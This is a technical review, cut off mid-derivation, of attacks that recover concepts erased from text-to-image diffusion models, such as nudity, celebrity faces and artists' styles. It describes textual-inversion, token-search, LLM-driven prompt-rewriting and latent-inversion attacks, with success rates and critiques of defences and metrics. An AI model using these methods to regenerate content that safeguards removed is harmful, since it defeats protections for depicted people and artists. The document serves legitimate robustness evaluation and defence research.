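# Recovering erased concepts from diffusion models: training-free black-box methods compared with optimisation and inversion attacks

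## How images are generated, how concepts are erased and what an attacker can reach

Concept erasure edits a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing a chosen object, artistic style or kind of content. Models such as Stable Diffusion learn from billions of captioned web pictures, including some that show things a developer may later want to remove, such as a living artist's style, a celebrity's face or pornography. Filtering the pictures and training again takes a lot of computation and doesn't work very well. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. On 4,703 prompts known to draw out inappropriate images, a nudity detector still flagged about 9% of that model's images, against 17% for version 1.4. Erasure edits the finished model instead, which takes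 a tiny fraction of the computation.

Researchers soon found that a model can often be made to generate a concept again after it has been erased. This is called recovery, though some papers say awakening or restoration. Some methods search for a prompt or a vector by gradient descent, others work backwards from an image of the concept, and a more recent group changes only the sampling procedure. Which methods succeed depends on which part of the model the erasure edited and how much of the system the attacker can access.

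### From noise to picture

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved this process from pixels to a latent, a smaller array of numbers into which an autoencoder compresses the image. Stable Diffusion follows this design. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, a network called the U-Net denoises the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

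Training consists of one narrow task. Take the latent z(0) of a training image, mix it with random noise, and have the U-Net predict the noise from the mixture, the caption and the step number t. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. A noise schedule a(t), which falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, fixes the proportions of the mixture:

z(t) = √a(t) · z(0) + √(1 − a(t)) · noise

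Generation runs the other way, from pure noise at the last step down to step 0. In the deterministic sampler DDIM, which Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, write out in full, each step uses the predicted noise ε twice:

clean guess = [z(t) − √(1 − a(t)) · ε] / √a(t)

z(t−1) = √a(t−1) · clean guess + √(1 − a(t−1)) · ε

The first line subtracts all the predicted noise to estimate the finished latent. The second puts back slightly less noise than was there before. DDIM adds no randomness during sampling, so the starting noise, the prompt and the settings fully determine the image. Anyone who can choose the starting noise therefore has an input besides the prompt.

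A prompt on its own steers rather weakly. Samplers therefore run the U-Net twice per step, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerate the difference. This is classifier-free guidance:

guided ε = ε(z, t, ∅) + w · [ε(z, t, c) − ε(z, t, ∅)]

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction, and w is the guidance scale. With w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction; Gandikota and colleagues used w = 7.5 when they measured image quality. Erasure usually targets the bracketed term. If the words "golf ball" don't change the prediction, or change it in the wrong direction, guidance does not steer the image towards a golf ball.

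The prompt reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each layer has two matrices that turn each word's embedding into a key and a value. The layer compares each region of the half-finished image with the keys and mixes in the values of the words that match. As Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) point out in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, the values carry the content that the prompt adds to the image.

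An object's features can also come from self-attention, which relates parts of the image to each other. When Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar car pictures, self-attention contributed car features whether or not the word "car" was in the prompt, while the contribution of cross-attention depended on the word being there.

### Taking a concept out

Gandikota and colleagues proposed ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which uses guidance to steer the model away from a concept. The method aims to make an image x less likely the more it looks like concept c, with η setting the strength of this effect.

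P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log P(c | x) is the gradient of log P(x | c) minus that of log P(x). In a diffusion model a noise prediction stands in, up to scale, for such a gradient. The wish then becomes a target for the noise prediction:

target = ε_old(z, t, ∅) − η · [ε_old(z, t, c) − ε_old(z, t, ∅)]

This is the guidance formula with w replaced by −η. Fine-tuning moves the new model's prediction for "golf ball" towards the target over 1,000 updates. A frozen copy of the original model supplies both terms, so the method needs the concept's name but no pictures. The same method can be applied to newer flow-matching models, which predict a velocity instead of noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes such a version among its baselines.

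ESD's loss constrains the model's predictions only when the prompt names the concept. Training affects predictions under other prompts, or no prompt, only through the shared weights. The ESD-x variant tunes only the cross-attention layers and erases the concept mostly when the prompt names it, which suits an artist's style. ESD-u tunes the rest of the U-Net and has a more global effect.

Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase objects. A classifier recognised a golf ball in 97.4% of the original model's images and in 5.8% after golf balls were erased. The average across ten object classes fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. Recognition of the unerased objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%, which is a large side effect of removing one object.

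UCE needs no gradient training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, so that the erased concept's words produce the output of some other text. An artist's name might map to "art", for instance. With e for the embedding of an erased concept, d for its destination and k for a concept to keep, the new matrix W minimises

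Σ ‖W·e − W_old·d‖² + Σ ‖W·k − W_old·k‖²

where the first sum runs over the erased concepts and the second over the kept ones. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit takes under a minute. Golf balls fell to 0.8% and the ten-object average to 2.6%, while recognition of the other objects stayed at 79.8%, without any list of concepts to keep. The method also scales, up to a point. After the erasure of 100 artists, image quality on ordinary captions was about that of the original. At 500 it collapsed, and FID, a distance between generated and real images, went from 14.5 to 72.4.

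On these figures UCE beats ESD on both counts, but the test prompts simply named the object. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Receler* that a text-side edit cuts the link between particular words and the picture, so a model with "car" erased may still draw jeeps. To measure this, they had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrases per object, such as a description of a stealth bomber for "airplane".

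Their own method inserts a small eraser network, 0.37% of the U-Net's size, after every cross-attention layer and trains it towards a negatively guided target like ESD's. A second loss confines its effect to the image regions that attend to the concept's words. The method also uses adversarial training, which alternates between two steps. First, an optimiser looks for extra prompt vectors that make the erased model's noise prediction match the original model's prediction for the concept, while the eraser stays frozen. The vectors are then frozen and the eraser is trained to defeat them.

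Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, argue that alternating between erasing a concept and searching for ways to bring it back damages benign images and still misses weak spots. They note that most robust methods are tested against attacks that alter a few words or tokens, whereas an attacker who can put an arbitrary vector into the prompt embedding has a much larger space to search. STEREO uses the alternation only to collect embeddings that restore the concept, storing each one before erasing again. It then returns to the original model and erases the concept once, steering away from the stored embeddings and using a harmless anchor concept to protect everything else.

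Attacks also repeatedly target a few other erasure methods. RECE alternates between editing the weights in closed form and deriving an embedding that would bring the concept back, according to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). MACE trains a small adapter for each concept and fuses the adapters in closed form, for up to 100 concepts at once according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). SPEED also edits the weights in closed form. Some methods fine-tune the text encoder and leave the U-Net unchanged, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) treats these as a separate group.

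### What lies open to the attacker

Stable Diffusion's first release came with a safety filter that anyone could switch off in the code. Gandikota and colleagues proposed the erasure method ESD for models whose weights are public, and claimed that even users with access to the weights could not circumvent it, but later attacks have disproved this. The ways an attacker can recover an erased concept depend on what they control, and most published attacks fall into four levels of access.

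| The attacker controls | What that allows | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| The text prompt | Typing words and looking at the result | A hosted generator |
| A starting image as well | Supplying a picture, which the model partly noises and then denoises under the prompt | An image-editing service |
| The sampler or the latents | Choosing the starting noise, adding noise between steps, changing w, often also passing in a ready-made embedding | A pipeline with open settings |
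| Weights and gradients | Computing how any input changes the output, retraining, removing parts | A downloaded model |

To generate from a starting image, the system encodes the image, adds noise up to some middle step t of the noise schedule, and denoises from there. A little noise leaves the image almost intact, but with a lot of noise only rough layout and colour remain, and the rest has to come from the prompt.

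Some erasure methods add a detachable module to the model, and anyone with access to the weights can undo the erasure just by removing it. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) excludes these methods from its comparison for this reason. Receler's eraser appears to be removable in the same way.

The papers broadly agree that white-box access means the bottom row of the table, but they use "black-box" in different ways. Srivatsan and colleagues use it for query-only access, where the attacker submits a prompt and receives an image. Weng and colleagues use it for an attack prepared on a stand-in model, an ordinary Stable Diffusion with the same architecture, and then transferred to the erased one. Their attacker doesn't need the erased model's weights, but does need a way to give that model a learned vector or a latent, which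 a service with only a text box doesn't provide.

"Training-free" is a separate property from "black-box", though people also confuse the two. An attack is training-free if it updates no weights and optimises no prompt, embedding or latent. The noise-based probe in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) is training-free but not black-box. It adds extra Gaussian noise to the latent after every denoising step, so that sampling explores more widely and may reach the suppressed concept. This involves no optimisation, but the attacker has to run the sampling loop. In another of the paper's tests, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the image. That test isn't black-box either, because it requires a way to insert a latent.

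Weng and colleagues' learned-embedding attack has the opposite combination. It is black-box by their definition but not training-free, because it runs 1,500 optimisation steps for each reference image on a stand-in model before it is applied to the erased one.

Researchers also use the term "training-free" loosely for erasure methods. Saha and colleagues call their eraser PARSE training-free because it edits the model by projecting the concept's directions out of the cross-attention values. But one stage of PARSE uses optimisation to search for embeddings that revive the concept.

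"Inversion" names two techniques that have almost nothing in common. Textual inversion uses gradient descent to learn a new embedding from reference pictures while the model stays frozen. Latent inversion, usually DDIM inversion, runs the sampler backwards from a picture to the noisy latent that would regenerate it, and involves no learning. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) uses "Concept Inversion" to mean textual inversion on an erased model.

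### Deciding whether the golf ball is back

Most studies report a success rate, the share of outputs in which an automatic judge finds the erased concept, but they use different judges. ESD and UCE calculated their object results with a ResNet-50 classifier, which picks the single best label from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Huang and colleagues and Weng and colleagues used GroundingDINO, which looks for a named object anywhere in the picture. For other kinds of concept, Chatthee and colleagues used a celebrity recogniser, the nudity detector NudeNet, and a vision-language model that answers yes or no.

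Such choices may matter a good deal. With plain prompts and no attack, UCE's average is 2.6% in its own paper, 4.4% in the tests of Lu and colleagues and 18.5% in those of Weng and colleagues. Weng and colleagues used the detector, but they also tested the broad classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset ("airplane" covers far more than "golf ball"), so the numbers don't separate the effect of the judge from that of the concept. A rate under attack means little without the original model's rate and the erased model's rate with no attack.

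A classifier can miss an object that is present or report one that is absent. It found a cassette player in only 15.6% of the original model's attempts at one. Whether the model draws them badly or the classifier misses them, a low rate after erasure is weak evidence that the concept is gone. A small golf ball in a scene full of golfers could count as absent because the classifier gives its top label to something else. After ESD erased churches, the classifier still found them in 54.2% of images, and Gandikota and colleagues explain that ESD tended to remove the crosses and leave the building. That could count as a failed erasure or a partly successful one, and the percentage doesn't distinguish them.

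The other common measure is the CLIP score, which uses a separate model, CLIP, that places images and texts in one space. The score is the similarity between an image and a text such as "golf ball". It is graded rather than yes or no like a classifier's output, which helps with half-recovered images, but its scale varies between papers. For unedited Stable Diffusion on 30,000 captions from the COCO image collection, the ESD paper reports 0.1592 and the UCE paper 31.32. In both papers, the real photographs score slightly lower than the generated images (0.1561 and 30.41), so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful picture.

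CLIP scores and classifier results also differ on which model is better erased. Lu and colleagues tested a model erased by gradient ascent, which trains it directly to make the concept less likely. Under plain prompts, its images had a CLIP score of 24.3 with the concept's name, against 22.4 for UCE, which suggests weaker erasure. But the classifier found the concept in 0.6% of its images, against 4.4% for UCE, which suggests stronger erasure. A plausible reason is that gradient ascent leaves the model drawing something similar to the concept, close enough to raise the CLIP score but not close enough for the classifier to detect. The results of any attack that starts from a look-alike object are ambiguous in the same way.

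Selecting the best of several images can raise either measure. For their noise-based probe, Lu and colleagues explored seven noise strengths, ran the probe several times and kept the image with the highest CLIP score for the concept. That is reasonable for testing whether the model can produce the concept at all, but it inflates a success rate. If a single attempt works 5% of the time, selecting from seven independent attempts works about 30% of the time, assuming the selector always spots a successful image.

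A low score on an erased model is evidence only about the inputs tested. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) describes increasing the strength of an edit until an erasure score drops below 0.24, and warns that this gives a false sense of security because Concept Inversion can still recover the concept. It proposes computing the score over learned embeddings as well as the concept's name.

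## Attacks that optimise a prompt or an embedding

An optimisation attack leaves the erased model unchanged and adjusts the input step by step until the model draws the erased concept. It needs a score that measures whether each step brought the output closer to the concept. The first attacks computed this score from the erased model's noise predictions, which requires access to its weights. Later attacks compute it with a text encoder, the original model or a detector run on the finished images. These later attacks count as black-box, but they still have to search for an input that works, and some of the searches are long.

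### Learning a new word

Textual inversion began as a way to teach an image model a user's own object from a few photographs. It puts a placeholder word v into a prompt such as "a photo of v" and learns the vector that stands for v. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 that vector has 768 numbers. The objective is the ordinary training loss:

v* = the v that minimises the average of ‖noise − ε(z(t), "a photo of v", t)‖²

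Textual inversion keeps the weights that model training would update fixed, and instead optimises v, the embedding of one word in the caption. Each step computes the network's error on a noised reference picture and uses the gradient of that error to update v. The error falls when v encodes information that helps the network denoise the picture. If the reference pictures show golf balls on grass, on sand and on a table, encoding the ball reduces the error most because the ball appears in every picture.

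*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, by Minh Pham and colleagues, applied this to erased models and called it Concept Inversion. Their attacker has the weights, knows which erasure method the developer used, can find example pictures with a search engine and has a fair amount of computing power. They ruled out changing the weights, since an attacker who could do that would fine-tune the concept back in.

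They tested seven erasure methods, which to their knowledge were all that existed for Stable Diffusion in September 2023. Two of these were ESD and UCE. Forget-Me-Not trains the cross-attention layers to put zero attention on the concept's words. Ablating Concepts retrains the model so that the concept's name produces a broader or similar concept, and Selective Amnesia makes the name produce a chosen set of substitute images while protecting the rest of the model. The other two methods leave the weights unchanged. Negative Prompt replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the concept's name, and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) does something similar with a strength that varies from step to step.

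For the object tests, Pham and colleagues generated images using either the object's name or the learned word, and counted how often a ResNet-50 classifier ranked the object first. The original model scored 96.2% on golf balls and averaged 77.9% over ten objects.

| Erasure method | Golf ball, plain name | Golf ball, learned word | Ten objects, plain name | Ten objects, learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
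| ESD | 0.0% | 28.6% | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 0.2% | 18.6% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 22.6% | 74.4% | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.0% | 28.4% | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Selective Amnesia | 3.0% | 49.0% | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | 45.2% | 88.4% | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| SLD (medium strength) | 60.2% | 98.8% | 23.0% | 79.5% |

The average across all seven methods rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. Pham and colleagues conclude that the attack can fully circumvent every method, but their numbers don't support so strong a claim. Under UCE, the attack recovered French horns in 99.4% of images, as often as the original model produced them, but golf balls in only 18.6%. After Forget-Me-Not, it recovered no churches or English springer spaniels. A low figure might mean that the erasure was thorough or that the search got stuck, and the classifier's results don't distinguish the two.

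The other kinds of concept gave similar results. Fifty people rated on a five-point scale how well images matched an artist's style, and the average rose from 1.31 for the erased models to 3.7 with the learned word. For two film actors, a celebrity recogniser's detection rate rose from 8.2% to 67.1%, compared with 90.9% for the original model. For nudity, the detector counted about 1.7 times as many hits with the learned word as on the original model. Pham and colleagues put the learned word in front of every prompt in the test, so this figure reflects how strongly the word adds the concept to images as well as whether the concept came back.

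Pham and colleagues tested whether textual inversion could teach a model something it never knew, in which case the attack would work even on a perfectly erased model. They trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without a particular digit, and compared well-known with poorly represented concepts in Stable Diffusion. In both experiments, textual inversion worked much worse when the training data lacked the concept.

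#### When the objective has to change

Plain textual inversion failed against Negative Prompt and SLD, although these two methods leave the whole concept in the weights. The guidance formula shows why. With c for the erased concept and p for the user's prompt, Negative Prompt computes

guided ε = ε(z, t, c) + w · [ε(z, t, p) − ε(z, t, c)]

If the user types the concept's own name, then p equals c, the bracket vanishes, and what remains is the golf-ball prediction without any amplification. This probably explains why 45.2% of the images still showed golf balls before any attack. An embedding that merely imitates the concept ends up in the same place. Pham and colleagues therefore changed the target. They looked for a v for which the guided prediction under Negative Prompt equals the prediction that ordinary guidance would have produced for the concept:

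ε(z, t, c) + w · [ε(z, t, v) − ε(z, t, c)] ≈ ε(z, t, ∅) + w · [ε(z, t, c) − ε(z, t, ∅)]

With this objective, the ten-object average rose from 28.6% to 76.2%, almost the original model's level. Attacking SLD took more work, because its correction at each step depends on the earlier corrections, and storing them all uses a lot of memory. The attack therefore approximates them from a subset of steps. It worked against most strengths of SLD. The maximum setting resisted it best, but sometimes changed the whole content of the picture.

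#### The input-filtering claim

Pham and colleagues think that the seven methods amount to input filtering. A developer erases "golf ball", checks the name and a few related prompts, and gets no golf balls, but other inputs still produce them. As further evidence, the researchers took a word learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased and gave it to the original model, which also produced that style. Since the word has much the same effect on a model that nobody has edited, it evidently doesn't rely on damage done by the erasure.

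"Filtering" is a loose description, though, because ESD and UCE change the network's weights, and no separate component inspects the prompt. If the edits only blocked certain words, one would also expect a learned word to restore golf balls to near 96%, but after UCE it restored them to 19%. The filtering claim fits the French horn results much better than the golf ball results.

### Searching among real words

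An attacker who can only enter text can't use a learned vector, so several attacks search for tokens, the words and word fragments in the text encoder's fixed vocabulary. This search is harder for gradient methods because a gradient gives a direction in a continuous space, while the tokens are separate points in that space. The token nearest to a vector that recovers the erased concept may fail to recover it.

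Two white-box attacks from 2023 set the pattern. Prompting4Debugging uses the original model as a teacher. It looks for a string of tokens p that makes the erased model predict the same noise as the original model predicts for the concept's name:

minimise over p: ‖ε_original(z(t), "golf ball", t) − ε_erased(z(t), p, t)‖²

The attacker does not need a reference picture but has to run both models. Receler's adversarial training includes a search for the same kind of match, but over free vectors instead of tokens.

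UnlearnDiffAtk, from *To Generate or Not?* (2023), drops the second model and uses a target picture of the concept. Its idea is that a diffusion model can also serve as a classifier. Add noise to a picture, have the model predict that noise under several candidate captions, and the caption with the smallest error is the one the model considers most probable. The attack searches for the tokens that score best as a caption for the target picture:

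minimise over p: ‖noise − ε_erased(z(t), p, t)‖²

Here z(t) comes from the target picture. The loss is the same as in textual inversion, but the search is restricted to tokens. The attack takes a gradient step and then projects the result back onto the permitted inputs. It needs no auxiliary classifier.

UnlearnDiffAtk soon became the standard test of whether an erasure is robust, and it is mostly run on nudity. A comparison published with the defence AdvUnlearn found success rates of 98% against Forget-Me-Not, 92% against SPM (an erasure method that attaches small adapters to the model), 80% against UCE and 73% against ESD. Other studies report lower rates for the same attack against ESD. *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) measured 61%. *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured 13.5%, though it also optimised the attack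 on the ESD model. With no attack, ESD's rate was already 46% in the first study and 10% in the second, so differences in prompts and detectors account for a large part of the gap between them.

Success also depends on the kind of concept. In tests by Han and colleagues on the ESD model, UnlearnDiffAtk raised the share of images showing dogs from 16% to 57%, but it failed to recover English springers, Van Gogh's style or Barack Obama. They attribute this to tokens being too coarse for narrow concepts. Many combinations of words will produce some kind of dog, but a particular face has to be described exactly, and a short string of existing tokens may not be able to do that. A freely optimised embedding can be more precise because it is not limited to existing tokens.

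A later attack, RECORD, uses coordinate descent, improving one part of the prompt at a time while the others stay fixed. Its developers say that earlier attacks work only in a restricted setting, and they report success rates ten times those of the previous best. A tenfold gain means that the earlier attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time in that comparison, far below the 60% to 98% that UnlearnDiffAtk often achieves elsewhere. The RECORD tests must therefore have been much harder for UnlearnDiffAtk. Fixed random seeds could produce such a difference, because the seed determines the starting noise, and a prompt tuned to one starting noise may do well there and poorly on fresh noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues, for instance, kept the original seed of every benchmark prompt.

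RECORD also optimised embeddings from many random starting points and found an embedding near each one that restored the concept. If this holds generally, blocking embeddings near the concept's name won't protect a model, because inputs that restore the concept also exist near unrelated prompts. The result also supports Srivatsan and colleagues' argument in *STEREO* for defending against arbitrary vectors as well as typed words.

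These searches take a lot of computation because they start from scratch for every prompt. *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attack prompts. The reward comes from the erased model's internal noise predictions, and the language model can apply what it learns to new prompts. The attacker still needs access to those noise predictions, which a hosted generator that returns only images does not provide.

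### Searching without the erased model's weights

#### Ring-A-Bell

Ring-A-Bell, also from 2023, searches for a prompt using only the text encoder, without running the erased model. It takes pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they contain the concept, subtracts the embeddings within each pair, and averages the differences to get a direction that represents the concept. It adds this direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt, then uses a genetic algorithm to find tokens whose embedding is close to the sum. The attacker can type these tokens into any model with the same encoder.

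The search's weakness is that it doesn't take into account how the developer erased the concept. An erasure that edits the U-Net leaves the text encoder intact, so the embedding will still point towards the concept, but the U-Net may no longer respond to it. As expected, published success rates vary widely. Komaei Koma and colleagues found nudity in 61% of the Ring-A-Bell attempts against Receler and in 2% of those against MACE. The original prompts had produced nudity in 12% of cases on the same MACE model, so the attack made it less frequent. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.21% for Receler and 3.95% for MACE. The two studies roughly agree about MACE but differ by a factor of fourteen about Receler.

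Golf balls were also difficult to recover. Komaei Koma and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 50 prompts containing the phrase "golf ball" and used them on a Receler model. A ResNet-50 classifier found golf balls in none of the images generated from the original prompts and in 8% of those generated after Ring-A-Bell had modified the prompts.

#### An embedding that transfers

Han and colleagues also use a learned vector, but they learn it on the original model. Their attacker has that model's weights and some reference pictures, but doesn't know which erasure method the developer used and can't optimise against the erased model. Like the stand-in attack of Weng and colleagues, this attack wouldn't work through an interface that accepts only text.

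Han and colleagues found that a vector learned by textual inversion on the original model usually fails to recover the concept from an erased model, although Pham and colleagues had shown that a word learned on an erased model also works on the original. Han and colleagues plotted vectors learned on the original model and on four erased ones, and the vectors from each model mostly formed a separate cluster. They suggest that on the original model the optimiser settles close to the concept's own name, since that is the nearest good solution, and that erasure methods target this same region.

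Their remedy is to force the optimiser to leave that region. It learns a vector on the original model, fine-tunes the model so that this vector produces only neutral images, learns a new vector on the altered model, and so on. Formally this is a min-max problem, in which the vector tries to lower the noise-prediction error and the weights try to raise it:

min over v, max over weights: average of ‖noise − ε(z(t), "a photo of v", t)‖²

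Raising the error directly would destroy the model's ability to generate images, so Han and colleagues replace that half of the problem with a milder one, which pulls the prediction for "a photo of v" towards the prediction for "a photo of". This guarantees a minimum error as long as the neutral prediction stays far enough from the true noise. STEREO uses the same kind of alternation for defence.

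They tested the vectors on models edited with UCE, ESD, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts. On average, the attack raised the share of images showing the concept from 23.3% to 94.5% for dogs, from 17.8% to 42.8% for English springers, from 0% to 45.3% for Van Gogh's style, and from 0% to 55.5% for Barack Obama.

The springer average overstates the attack's success, because Forget-Me-Not had barely erased the breed and its model drew springers in 69% of images with no attack. On the other three models the attack reached 47% (UCE), 21% (Ablating Concepts) and 13% (ESD), an average of 27%. Access to the erased model could also still help with a narrow concept. Concept Inversion, run directly on the Ablating Concepts model, recovered springers in 58% of images, almost three times the rate of the transferred vector. But the vector it learned on the Forget-Me-Not model recovered springers in only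 2% of images when used on the Ablating Concepts model.

In a further test with five celebrities, the vectors worked in 58% to 81% of images, depending on the erasure method. The same vectors worked in 86% of images on the original model, so erasure accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%. The search also produces a series of candidate vectors, only some of which transfer to the erased model. An attacker would have to try them on that model to find out which, so some queries to it seem unavoidable.

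#### A language model that revises prompts

BEAP, the attack by Komaei Koma and colleagues, needs the least access of any in this group. The attacker enters prompts and sees the resulting pictures, but has no access to the erased model's text encoder. A language model (DeepSeek-V3.1 in the main tests) writes ten paraphrases of a starting prompt, and the erased model generates a picture from each. Three programs score the pictures for presence of the erased concept, agreement with the starting prompt and visual quality. The language model receives some of the better prompts and their scores, and writes ten more. The search ends when a picture meets the threshold on all three scores, or after ten rounds (at most 100 pictures).

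BEAP also supplies the language model with a list of words related to the concept. It finds these words by subtracting sentence pairs, as Ring-A-Bell does, but uses a separately obtained text encoder and an ordinary English word list. The resulting prompts are readable sentences. The related words raised the average success rate across five erasure methods only slightly, from 94.6% to 97.8%. Against ESD, the rate was higher without them (99%, compared with 95%).

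These rates are for nudity on 200 benchmark prompts, measured by a detector that hadn't guided the search. White-box UnlearnDiffAtk reached 56.2% on the same models, 41.6 percentage points below BEAP, despite having far more access. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported a gain of over 60% and about fifteen prompts per success. The results in the October revision don't match that gain as a difference in percentage points, since even Ring-A-Bell, which averages 42%, is only 55.8 points below BEAP. "Over 60%" would be true as a relative increase over either attack (the gain over UnlearnDiffAtk is 74%), but the revision doesn't express its results that way. The prompt count has also changed, to an average of 32.1 images per starting prompt, with failed searches counted at the full 100.

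BEAP's 97.8% success rate also needs careful interpretation. The unmodified benchmark prompts produced nudity in only 50% of cases on the original model and 46% on the ESD model, so ESD had removed very little on these prompts before BEAP was applied. BEAP's rate is also almost twice the original model's, which shows that its prompts are more explicit than the benchmark's. More explicit prompts would raise the rate on any model that still responds to them.

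Best-of-N selection adds to this. In most of these tests, the average search reached its first hit on the separate detector several rounds before it passed all three thresholds. A success on that detector therefore seems to mean that at least one of up to 100 pictures set it off, whereas the plain prompts didn't get 100 attempts. A useful control would give the erased model the same number of paraphrases without any feedback, to separate the effect of the search from that of the number of tries. When the picture also had to match the starting prompt and look good, BEAP's average fell to 53.2% and UnlearnDiffAtk's to 18.8%. That comparison favours BEAP, because the two additional scores had guided its search.

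The golf-ball test is smaller but easier to interpret. The original model produced a golf ball for 98% of the 50 plain prompts, and the Receler model produced none. BEAP succeeded on the Receler model with 92% of these prompts, and in 66% of cases the picture also passed the other two thresholds. A successful search took about five rounds, or 50 pictures. Selecting among many pictures helps here too, but retries alone are a much less plausible explanation because the plain prompts never produced a golf ball on this model.

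Komaei Koma and colleagues ran the same test on UCE. BEAP reached 100%, but this means very little because the UCE model already generated golf balls for 88% of the plain prompts. The UCE paper reports 0.8% after erasure, and Pham and colleagues found 0.2%, both with short prompts that did little more than name the object. Either the longer prompts in this test are enough to bypass the edit, or this particular edit failed. Komaei Koma and colleagues favour the second explanation.

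### What the newer erasure methods withstand

Developers of erasure methods now test against these attacks, and some report low success rates. AdvUnlearn trains the model against adversarial prompts, which reduces UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity to 21%, compared with 73% against ESD in the same comparison. Image quality is somewhat worse, with FID (lower is better) rising from 16.7 for the original model to 19.3. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the concept and reduces the success rate to 11%, but its FID is 33.6, double that of the original model. A model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly, so a low success rate is good evidence of erasure only if the model's other images remain good.

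The lowest figure comes from Semantic Surgery, the method of Xiong and colleagues, which reports 0.0% against UnlearnDiffAtk. It changes no weights and edits the prompt's embedding before the diffusion model receives it. With e for the embedding of the whole prompt, the edit is

e_new = e − ρ · (e_concept − e_empty)

The bracket is the difference between the embedding of the concept's name and that of an empty prompt. The factor ρ estimates how strongly the prompt contains the concept. To calculate it, Semantic Surgery measures the cosine similarity between e and the bracket, compares it with a threshold β and passes the result through a steep S-shaped function:

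ρ = sigmoid((cosine − β) / 0.02)

If ρ is below 0.5, the method leaves the prompt unchanged. This protects harmless prompts well, and in the artistic-style tests, image quality on ordinary captions was identical to the original model's. The method also works on paraphrased prompts. Across ten everyday object classes, a detector found the erased object in 2.0% of images from these prompts, compared with 10.0% for Receler and 13.8% for MACE. An optional second stage checks the finished image and repeats the edit if the concept is still there, but Xiong and colleagues turned this stage off for the attack tests.

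Semantic Surgery failed on four of 380 Ring-A-Bell prompts (1.05%), and MACE failed on fifteen. SLD and SAFREE, two other methods that work at sampling time, failed on 78.7% and 55.8%. One would expect Semantic Surgery to do well against this attack, because Ring-A-Bell moves the prompt's embedding along a concept direction built from sentence pairs, and Semantic Surgery measures and subtracts a very similar direction.

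The 0.0% has no such comparison, because Xiong and colleagues list no other defence under UnlearnDiffAtk. Its strength as evidence depends on whether the attack was adapted to the defence, that is, whether its gradients passed through the subtraction and the calculation of ρ. An attack that optimises tokens for the undefended diffusion model will find a prompt rich in the concept, which is what Semantic Surgery detects and removes. Such an attack would almost certainly fail, and its failure would not show how well the defence resists an attacker who knows about it.

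An attack that includes the defence could still fail because the defence provides too little useful gradient. The S-shaped function is so steep that, at a cosine just 0.1 above the threshold, its slope is under 3% of the slope at the threshold. The cutoff at 0.5 adds a jump where there is no useful gradient. A gradient search may therefore get almost no indication of how to lower ρ, even though suitable prompts exist. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have repeatedly found defences that looked strong until someone replaced the uninformative gradient with a smoother approximation.

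The results for Negative Prompt give a similar reason for caution. Like Semantic Surgery, it leaves the weights intact and resisted plain textual inversion, but an attack with a changed objective then recovered objects almost as often as the original model drew them. An equivalent test for Semantic Surgery would search for an embedding that stays below the threshold β and still makes the model draw the concept. Han and colleagues' search already moves away from the concept's own name, and BEAP needs no gradient, so a steep function wouldn't stop it. Xiong and colleagues' adversarial tests cover only Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk.

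## Attacks that invert an image into the erased model

The attacks in the previous section all change the erased model's text input, while latent inversion changes the starting noise. The attacker works backwards from a picture of the erased concept, such as a golf ball, to a noisy latent, then runs the erased model forwards from that latent. If the output shows the golf ball, the model can still generate at least that particular one.

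The attacker must therefore already have an image of the concept. They also need a pipeline that accepts a precomputed latent. Computing that latent requires the erased model's weights, unless the attacker uses a stand-in model.

### Running the sampler backwards

Because DDIM is deterministic, rearranging its sampling step gives the noisier latent z(t) in terms of z(t−1):

z(t) = A · z(t−1) + B · ε(z(t), t)

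A = √(a(t) / a(t−1))

B = √(1 − a(t)) − A · √(1 − a(t−1))

A and B depend only on the noise schedule. A is slightly below 1, so the picture fades a little at each step. The second term adds the noise that the network would have removed at that step.

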